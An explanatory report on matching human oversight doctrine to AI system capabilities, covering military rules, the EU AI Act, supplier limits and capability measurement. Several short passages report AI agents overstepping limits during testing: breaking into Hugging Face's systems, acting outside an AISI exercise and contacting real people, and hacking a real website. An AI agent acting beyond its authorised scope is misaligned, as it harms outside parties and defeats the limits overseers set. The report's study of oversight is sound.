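# Matching human oversight and escalation doctrine to the capabilities of deployed AI systems

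## What oversight doctrine is and how a system's abilities get ahead of it

Doctrine is an organisation's agreed rules and habits for using a capability, including who decides what. It is a military term, but most organisations that handle dangerous or expensive things have something similar. Nuclear plants have operating procedures, airlines have flight manuals, and trading firms limit what a dealer may buy without asking. Oversight doctrine is the part that covers supervision. For an AI system, it sets out what the system may do alone, who watches it, who hears about problems and who can switch it off.

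These questions matter most for AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to act, such as by running code or sending messages. A person still has to decide what to do with a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may act before anyone reads its output. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

### Command, authority and escalation

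Command arrangements set who gives orders to whom. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control for a lawful objective. Machines are not part of that succession. Rules of engagement, which are narrower, are orders on when, where and against whom forces may use force. Delegated authority means the decisions a person or system may make without asking first.

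Armies have long used delegation to cope with speed. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the practice called mission command to the Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century, when distances and speeds became too great for a general to direct everything from the centre. In NATO's version, the superior sets the goal and the subordinate decides how to achieve it. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, compared this to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and receives wide freedom in return. An AI system can be given that freedom but cannot be held accountable for how it uses it. The same paper points out that a court can convict a commander who makes a criminal mistake, but not a robot. Whoever delegates a decision to a machine therefore remains responsible for it.

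Military writers use "escalation" in two senses. Inside an organisation, it means passing a decision or a warning to someone with more authority. Between states, it means a confrontation growing in intensity or scope, for which "conflict escalation" is the safer term. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a Pentagon press release on counter-drone weapons that gives a good example of the first sense. Every obstacle to approving such a weapon must have an owner, a timeline and an escalation path, and if the approving official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the office of the Secretary of War. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) This rule exists to speed up approvals, and the requester is reporting a delay, but a warning about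 a misbehaving system also needs a condition that triggers it, a deadline and a recipient.

### Three roles for a supervisor

Oversight means watching, approving, interrupting or reversing what a system does. The supervisor is the person who has that job while the system is working, and an organisation can give the supervisor one of three roles.

Under the strictest arrangement, usually called having a human "in the loop", the supervisor approves each action before the system takes it. For example, since 8 September 2026 the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to software functions that matter for security or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

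A supervisor "on the loop" watches the system act and can interrupt it. Crews of the US Patriot air-defence missile system have this role when it runs in automatic mode. If the supervisor is absent or distracted, every action goes ahead, whereas a system that needs approval would have to wait.

The third role is to review actions afterwards by reading records, checking samples and undoing what can still be undone. The common description of such a system as running with the human "out of the loop" is a little misleading, because someone set its limits beforehand and can withdraw its authority later, though nobody can stop a particular action before it happens. Review depends on records. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, a memo for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, observes that commanders who lack reliable logs cannot diagnose mistakes or refine tactics.

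The loop vocabulary is not settled. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, omits "out of the loop" and adds "near the loop", where people influence how the system frames a problem, which thresholds it applies and what it is trying to achieve. She wants authority to move between these arrangements as the tempo and the danger of conflict escalation change. That seems right but incomplete. One system may need approval for some actions and only review for others, but the doctrine then needs a rule for who decides when to switch, possibly in the middle of a fast operation.

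### The doctrine gap

A doctrine gap is the set of actions a system can take, or situations it can meet, for which no rule specifies who is responsible or how to respond. A gap can exist even when the system works exactly as its makers intended, and its users may then disagree about who should have stopped it.

The most obvious way a gap opens is when a state brings in a new system. India deployed Akashteer, an air-defence network that uses AI, in 2024, before its procedures were fully written. Kreps says that this brought a short-term advantage but left doctrine behind. She gives the case only one sentence and does not say which procedures were missing or whether their absence caused any problems. The case is therefore evidence that a state will deploy a system before finishing its procedures, but not of the consequences.

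An update to an existing system can do the same thing less visibly. Ukraine's Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors for commanders. Its developers changed the live software while units were fighting, delivering updates in days and adding features such as automated target recognition. A good rule for reading positions off a shared map would not cover what an officer should do once the map also shows proposed targets. Because the system keeps its name and login screen, nobody has an obvious occasion to ask whether the rules still fit.

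Old tools also cause trouble in new settings. Ukrainian soldiers first coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. The messages were encrypted, but the apps leaked metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where) and scattered the records of what people had agreed. Metadata leaks that are tolerable in civilian life can help an enemy aim missiles in a war. In September 2024, about two and a half years after the full-scale invasion, the government banned Telegram on state-issued devices.

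Sometimes a rule exists, but its wording doesn't cover the system. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. If that is correct, a regulation written only for the drone or the missile leaves out the part that chooses what to strike and when.

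Doctrine lags behind a system's abilities for mostly good reasons. People write it from experience, so someone has to use a capability first. Different branches then have to agree on it, usually in committee, because a rule that suits one unit can endanger a neighboring one. Instructors must teach it until staff can follow it under pressure. Developers can change software in weeks without going through any of these steps.

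Doctrine has lagged behind capability before. Kreps cites the early laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War and the US Navy's first attempts at networked battle management, which worked long before they were widely used. Long testing, disputes between the services and slow doctrine kept them in trials and niche roles for years. Akashteer, by contrast, went into use before the doctrine for it was ready. Kreps writes that the gap between technical possibility and doctrine has shrunk from years to months. That fairly describes the time from prototype to battlefield, but her memo gives no sign that anyone now writes or teaches doctrine faster.

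### How AI reaches the armed forces

How far a gap has opened, and whether anyone knows about it, depends partly on how the system came in. Kreps distinguishes four routes.

Leadership starts sanctioned programmes and gives them money and a senior sponsor. Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to detect objects automatically in drone video, went from training algorithms to live operations in under a year. The Pentagon has also awarded contracts of up to $200 million to firms such as OpenAI and Google, bypassing lengthy acquisition delays. In such programmes, a system's abilities can get far ahead of oversight doctrine, but there is an official who can be ordered to close the gap.

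Military exercises are a more cautious route. At Talisman Sabre 2025, allied forces tried ConductorOS, a BigBear.ai tool that combines sensor data to help people make decisions. Operators learn quickly there, and developers get their feedback immediately. But an exercise may lack the stress and unpredictability of a real opponent, so a tool can look readier than it is.

Units also pick up commercial or open-source tools without going through procurement, as soldiers did with commercial GPS receivers in the 1990s. Kreps calls this "shadow" adoption. During exercises in the Pacific, a US soldier paired a reconnaissance drone with a second drone, flown through its own camera, to improve targeting. He had no directive or training for the tactic. This route is the hardest to oversee because nobody can assign a supervisor to a tool they do not know about. Kreps proposes that commanders offer approved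 alternatives and that units report whatever else they use. Reporting seems more urgent, because a force can start it before it has alternatives to offer.

The last way a system's abilities can get ahead of doctrine is through updates in theatre. Delta, for example, has official backing, but its software keeps changing under battlefield conditions.

Differences between allies add another complication. According to Kreps, NATO officials at the Sigonella air station in Italy have acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI systems. Each force may have a doctrine that is complete by its own standards, but two forces can still interpret the same data differently, and no rule determines whose interpretation counts.

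### The pressure to field quickly in 2026

American policy in 2026 strongly favours speed. On 9 January the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, followed them with a speech on 12 January (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). The Department of War's AI strategy memo (2026) calls for an "AI-first" force and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what a system does and what people want from it. The memo asks for the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

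The memo addresses doctrine by requiring each service chief and combatant commander to name an official responsible for developing AI capabilities alongside ways of fighting. The measurements it orders cover speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, but not how often a supervisor catches a system's mistakes.

The White House memorandum, which President Trump signed on 5 June, also tells agencies to speed up adoption. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), notes agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. But the memorandum requires that AI systems be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It keeps commanders accountable, and it orders an update to Directive 3000.09, the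 Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days and a review every year after that. An annual review is quick for military policy, but given the January memo's 30 days, a unit could receive several successive models between reviews.

On 30 September Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star commander. He argued that war now changes faster than the Pentagon can adapt to support it, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon intends to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. The command does not exist yet, and an interim effort called Project Agincourt is to prepare the way for it by 1 October 2027. The National Law Review notes that its commander would need Senate confirmation and that some of the powers Hegseth described may need legislation.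 US Southern Command set up a similarly named body for its own region in April (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Inside Government Contracts puts the fiscal 2027 budget request for the existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at about $54 billion, up from roughly $226 million, though Congress may not appropriate that amount.

Supporters of these measures believe that a slower force loses. Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and held that the side that completes the cycle faster can make its opponent's decisions obsolete before they take effect. Annett applies the idea to AI, arguing that advantage goes to whoever can act coherently at the speed of computation across land, sea, air, space and computer networks. Hegseth draws a related lesson from Ukraine, where drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an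 estimate cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he calls for a system built to adapt, whichever type of drone happens to be winning.

The argument for making decisions quickly in a fight does not automatically support adopting new software quickly. Boyd's cycle concerns the speed of decisions, while the January memo is largely about how fast new software reaches the troops. A force could adopt a system slowly and then use it very quickly. The better case for quick adoption comes from Ukraine. When the enemy keeps changing tactics, a tool held back for a year until its manual is ready may no longer be worth having. This is a serious point, and it would be foolish to respond by delaying all adoption until committees have finished their work.

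This does not mean the rules can wait. The Prussian generals dealt with the problem of speed by making delegation more explicit. Kreps imagines two allied teams that receive the same intelligence feed. One fires on the system's recommendation, while the other waits for a human review. As a result, the teams delay the strike, duplicate surveillance and waste fuel. This thought experiment is not evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows how a missing rule can slow down a force that was trying to move faster.

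### An invented network operator

The same difficulty arises in systems without weapons. Suppose a company that runs an electricity network has 12 AI agents repairing faults in its computer systems around the clock. Each agent takes 20 actions an hour, 5 of which need a person's approval. Together the agents take 240 actions an hour, or 5,760 a day. They send 60 approval requests an hour, or one a minute, including overnight. The other 180 actions each hour go ahead without approval.

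The invented company already has rules for its human technicians, who work on one fault at a time and telephone the shift manager when they are unsure. Nobody wrote those rules for the agents. A supplier's update might later let the agents change passwords as well as restart servers, or a manager might move them from the billing computers to the ones in the control room. Either change could be made routinely, without a meeting, and would widen the gap between the rules and what the agents can do.

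To close the gap, the hypothetical operator would first find out what existing rules require, then record what the agents can do on the systems where they will work. It would decide which decisions the agents may take alone, choose the supervisor's role for the rest, and check that supervisors have the time and attention for that role. It would then set the conditions for escalating a decision or stopping an agent, and establish a route for warnings to reach someone who can act. Armed forces must also prevent a system's actions from escalating a conflict. Finally, the operator would test the procedures and revise them whenever the agents change.

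## Finding out what existing rules already require

Before writing new rules, a deployer needs a list of the rules it already has to follow. Laws, government policies, contracts and the organisation's own manuals may all apply to the same system, and often no single office keeps track of them. For each rule, the list should record which systems it covers, what it requires, who can waive it and what it leaves the deployer to decide. The last entry is often the longest, because rules on human oversight tend to require that someone can supervise a machine without specifying who, how closely they must watch or how many machines they can watch at once.

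### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

When the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, the United States became the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign group Human Rights Watch. The latest published version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group. For example, the operator may choose a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

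The best-known requirement is that both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require anyone to approve each shot, and the directive never defines "appropriate". The directive also does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters before its release (Breaking Defense, 2023).

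Other duties are more specific. The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. The controls must show clearly which actions belong to the operator and which to the system. After a weapon enters service, its owners must test changes to it and watch for new conditions that call for more testing. But three of ten officials on military AI projects told the US audit office they did not know whether such monitoring would continue after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

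The directive also requires the heads of the services to develop doctrine, tactics and training for these weapons, review them periodically, and certify that operators have had the training. In principle, this should prevent a doctrine gap, but how well it does so depends partly on whether anyone checks before the weapon goes into use. The Department of Defense requires a check by its most senior officials only for some weapons.

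That check is called senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A similar panel must approve it again before fielding, after verifying that its doctrine, training and controls have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode;
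- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for example by disabling electronics.

An exempt weapon still needs doctrine and training, but these three officials do not confirm that it has them. Ordinary procurement rules may provide another check.

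Combatant commanders need specific approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption, even if they only change a setting on a semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon that has passed review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. These are sensible things to watch in any AI system, including unarmed ones. But the directive gives no measure of "substantially", so when software changes every few weeks, much depends on who decides whether a change is substantial.

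The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The separate duties to design for human judgment and to train operators still apply, but the weapon skips the review that would show whether anyone had met them. Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict that review is in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

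### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or any system that is not a weapon. It therefore does not cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computers. On an ordinary reading, it also does not cover a program that ranks targets for an officer, even if the officer accepts nearly everything the program suggests. CSIS wants to correct this second omission by treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system.

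A system that falls outside this directive may still be subject to other rules. For example, the Pentagon's September instruction on AI-assisted programming treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires teams to record the models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk. A deployer who searched only for rules on autonomous weapons would miss it.

Some rules are also hard to find. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but unpublished. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reporters who saw it found that it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the supervisor from approving actions to watching them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions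 and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine anticipates future systems. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive explains what an appropriate level of judgment is or who determines it. It prefers "meaningful human control", the more common phrase in international talks, because control includes the physical ability to act as well as judgment. The 2023 revision deleted several references to control. A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment.

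American officials have defended the vagueness as deliberate. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, the US Mission to the United Nations argued in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on a weapon's function and operating environment, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. A gun that has seconds to stop a missile does not leave time for the deliberation possible with a drone that circles for an hour.

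The defenders are right that one level cannot suit every weapon, but that is no reason to leave the level unwritten for each weapon. The directive already requires doctrine for each system, and that doctrine could specify what the operator must know, decide and be able to stop. Human Rights Watch's question about who decides also has a partial answer, since three named officials must be satisfied before a reviewed weapon enters service. It is much less clear who decides for a weapon that is exempt from review.

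Just Security calls for definitions that fit current weapons, a more modest change than a new standard. In one example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The operator selected a specific group, as the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for the individual tanks. The directive's glossary rules out general classes of target but does not specify how long a group remains the one the operator chose.

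Another example is the Altius drone, made by the US defence company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still decide whether to attack. A procedure and a design choice therefore make the weapon semi-autonomous, although it is capable of more autonomy. Whoever lists the rules for such a system should also record who can change the procedure, because changing it could put the weapon in a different legal category without any new hardware.

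The White House memorandum allowed 90 days to update the directive, making the revision due by 3 September 2026. No revised text appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the revision quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had written to Hegseth with concerns about a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. For now, a deployer can work from the 2023 text but should ask the Pentagon's policy office whether anything has replaced it.

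### Britain, Australia and the UN talks

Britain's main rulebook, JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, not just in weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, so staff have a named person to go to. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". That can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so the phrase is about as open-ended as the American one.

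Australia has put less weight on a single phrase. Its 2019 paper for the UN weapons talks described a "system of control" built up in layers, from legal review, design and testing, through training and limits on use, to evaluation afterwards. This is a realistic account of how armed forces control any weapon. But the staff responsible for one layer can assume that another layer will catch a problem, so an organisation that adopts this system still needs to name who is responsible for each layer.

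Many governments want binding international rules on autonomous weapons. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations are calling for regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. By 2023, more than 70 countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regarded a new treaty as necessary, urgent and achievable, according to Human Rights Watch. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For the rest, it would restrict the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and require human supervision.

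The United States has opposed negotiating new law and argued for voluntary commitments, but its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support. The argument for a treaty is strongest where a government can waive or rewrite the national policy that is supposed to restrain it. But countries do not agree on what a treaty would restrict. According to Just Security, disagreement over definitions is one reason the talks have failed to reach their main goals after more than a decade.

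These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a mandate to negotiate. The convention's expert group was due to report to a review conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. Even deciding to open negotiations would not change a deployer's present duties, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of each one.

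### The EU's rules for civilian systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the provider, who develops an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it. Its strictest oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in employment, policing and critical infrastructure.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The provider builds some safeguards into the system and may leave others for the deployer to put in place.

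Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A trained technician who has to find a manager before stopping a faulty system may not have enough authority to meet this standard. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. It must report serious incidents, and the Act sets deadlines for reports to the authorities.

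The Act's list of what the person must be able to do is more useful to a supervisor than the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the Act requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context. Like the Pentagon, it leaves the amount open, with no maximum number of approval requests per hour or minimum number of supervisors per shift.

The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a supplier sells the same software to an army and an electricity company, the company's use can still fall under the Act. The National Law Review reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A deployer could wait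 until then to comply, but an agent needs a competent supervisor from the day it is installed.

### Duties that an official can waive

A list of rules should include the waivers. For example, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) revised its AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons, and cannot waive laws, regulations or government-wide policy.

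The directive still prohibits staff from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or the denial of benefits. But because the ban is the department's own, the officer can apparently lift it unless a higher rule prevents that. The January 2025 version required oversight for AI that affected safety or rights, and for AI used in significant or final decisions. The revised version requires it for "high-impact" AI, meaning uses where the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. An office could argue that its system falls outside this definition because it only informs staff, but whether that is true depends on how often staff overrule it.

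Allowing exceptions can be reasonable, because no drafter foresees every emergency and people who cannot get an exception sometimes ignore the rule. The Pentagon's waiver requires an urgent military need and a decision by the department's second most senior official. At DHS, the chief AI officer can both approve a use of AI and waive the rules for it, and MeriTalk does not mention an emergency requirement. It would be better to give the power to waive the rules to someone who did not approve the system, and to make each waiver expire.

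### Limits set by a supplier

A supplier can restrict how a customer uses its system even where the law does not. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring the Pentagon's AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. By the start of October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline on the defence news site C4ISRNET.

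The Pentagon's position in the order was that the law should set the limit. Anthropic wanted the contract to keep two further limits. The difference matters because American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" can include a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human input. The Pentagon later said that its AI does not do this, so the safeguard on weapons would probably have restricted it little at the time. If so, that part of the dispute was mainly about who would decide on future uses.

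Both positions have merit. A commander cannot plan an operation around a supplier who might refuse to support part of it, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and has no obligation to sell the model for tasks that the supplier considers unsafe. Neither position amounts to oversight doctrine, because even when a contract prohibits some uses, someone in the customer's organisation still has to supervise the uses it permits.

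In a June memorandum, the White House has since directed agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains. This strengthens the government's position and may discourage suppliers from insisting on limits. A military user could also lose a model because of a dispute it had no part in, so it should know how it would work without that model.

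### Open questions for the network operator

Suppose the invented electricity company is in the EU. Directive 3000.09 does not bind it, but the AI Act may treat its 12 agents as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or supplying electricity. An agent that restarts billing servers probably does not qualify, but one that repairs the control room's computers might. A manager who moved an agent from one job to the other could change the company's legal duties, so the company has to decide who checks for that before the move.

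The company would also have to decide whether its shift manager has the competence and authority Article 26 requires, and who takes over when the manager is asleep or busy. If it borrowed the Pentagon's test for modified weapons, it would need to define which supplier updates are substantial enough to reopen an approval. The contract should state whether the supplier must announce those updates in advance and whether it can withdraw the agents at short notice. The company also needs to name a person who can grant an exception during a power cut, and set when that exception ends.

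None of these rules determines which 5 of an agent's 20 hourly actions should need approval. The hypothetical company may have copied that choice from its supplier's default settings. If so, nobody there has decided whether it suits an electricity network.

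## Recording what the system can do where it will be used

People need to know what the agents can do to choose those 5 actions sensibly. A capability record is a short written account of what one version of a system can do in one setting. It covers what the system can access, what it can do with that access, how reliably it works in that setting and how often it goes beyond its instructions. The results define the system's operating envelope, meaning the tasks, settings and conditions in which someone has shown that it works well enough.

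Purchase documents describe a system's intended use, but oversight doctrine also has to cover what happens when the system does something else. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave AI agents a hacking exercise in three simulated environments. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. Scientific American reported that AISI had also deliberately given the agents access to the real internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted outside the exercise, and some of them contacted real people.

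A record of the intended use would have listed three simulated environments, while a record of what the agents could reach would have included the internet and noted that only the wording of the instructions kept them off it. The intended use still matters because it determines which tasks to test first.

### What the system can reach, and what it can do there

Reach consists of tools (the programs an agent can run), credentials (the passwords and keys it holds) and networks (the computers it can connect to). The person writing the record should collect these from the live system, because design documents describe what somebody meant to set up. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes how Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, mistakenly gave some of those models internet access during an exercise involving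 a made-up company. The models broke into a real website that shared the company's name. A record copied from the test plan would have missed this access, which someone could have found in a minute by logging in to the agents' machine and trying to open an outside web page.

The record should also include access that the system could gain indirectly. An agent may find a password that a technician left in a file, or email somebody who has more access than it does. A complete list could become very long, but much of the length will come from permissions that the job does not need, and it is better to remove those than to document them.

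A new model can quickly change what a system is able to do with the same permissions. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A network connection that was fairly safe to give to the first model might be dangerous to give to the third.

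*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment, because AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks for this test. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do. A deployer could use them as a reason to check its own network connections, but not as an estimate of how often its agents would attack anything.

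### How reliably it works

A reliability figure needs a success threshold, the share of attempts that must succeed before the deployer will rely on the system for a task. The best-known measurements come from the research organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects an agent to succeed at a given rate. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each AI agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

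In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" for 50% success. For 80% success it was only about 3 hours, though Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and METR (2026) had already described the set as nearly saturated in a February progress report. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR does not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra. Naam cites Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, but Todd extrapolated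 this from Anthropic's internal capability index.

If an organisation planned on the 50% figure and gave its agents 16-hour jobs, about half would fail, compared with a fifth if it kept to 3-hour jobs. Retrying would not reliably fix the failures. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The record should therefore identify which kinds of task fail, as well as how many.

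The "16 hours" figure measures the difficulty of a task. METR says explicitly that it does not mean the agent can work unsupervised for 16 hours, though a manager might also read it that way. An agent often finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

Even an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs, since it allows one failure in five. METR's curve can be used to make a rough estimate for stricter thresholds. Shortening the task from 16 hours to 3 hours, about a fivefold cut, raises the odds of success from even to 4 to 1. On this curve, each further cut of the same proportion multiplies the odds by four, so a 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to 1, would require tasks of a little under 4 minutes. This is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

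Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He is right, but METR mainly uses the figure to compare models over time, and 50% works well enough for that, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. A deployer has a different purpose and should set the success threshold for each task according to how bad a failure would be and whether anyone would notice it.

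### From the laboratory to the workplace

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score the results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of further differences from real work: the tasks involve no other autonomous agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. A repair on an electricity company's network may differ from the tasks in all of these ways. Most of METR's tasks also come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and computer use. METR found that horizons in these domains grew similarly but differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

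Some AI companies have begun to publish results from their own offices. A November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average would hide that difference, so the record needs a separate line for each type of task.

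These workplace figures also have problems. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Successful tasks can also involve a good deal of human help. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A deployer that didn't provide similar supervision would probably not achieve the same success rate.

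Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward to allow for vague or impossible requests. METR-style estimates are 33 to 41 times longer, partly because they measure human time differently. METR's professionals have little background in the task they are given, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish as much as ten times faster. Allowing for that would still leave a three- to fourfold gap, although Naam extrapolated his METR-style estimates from another index. The exact ratio is doubtful, but a deployer would be unwise to record a laboratory score as if it described its own workplace.

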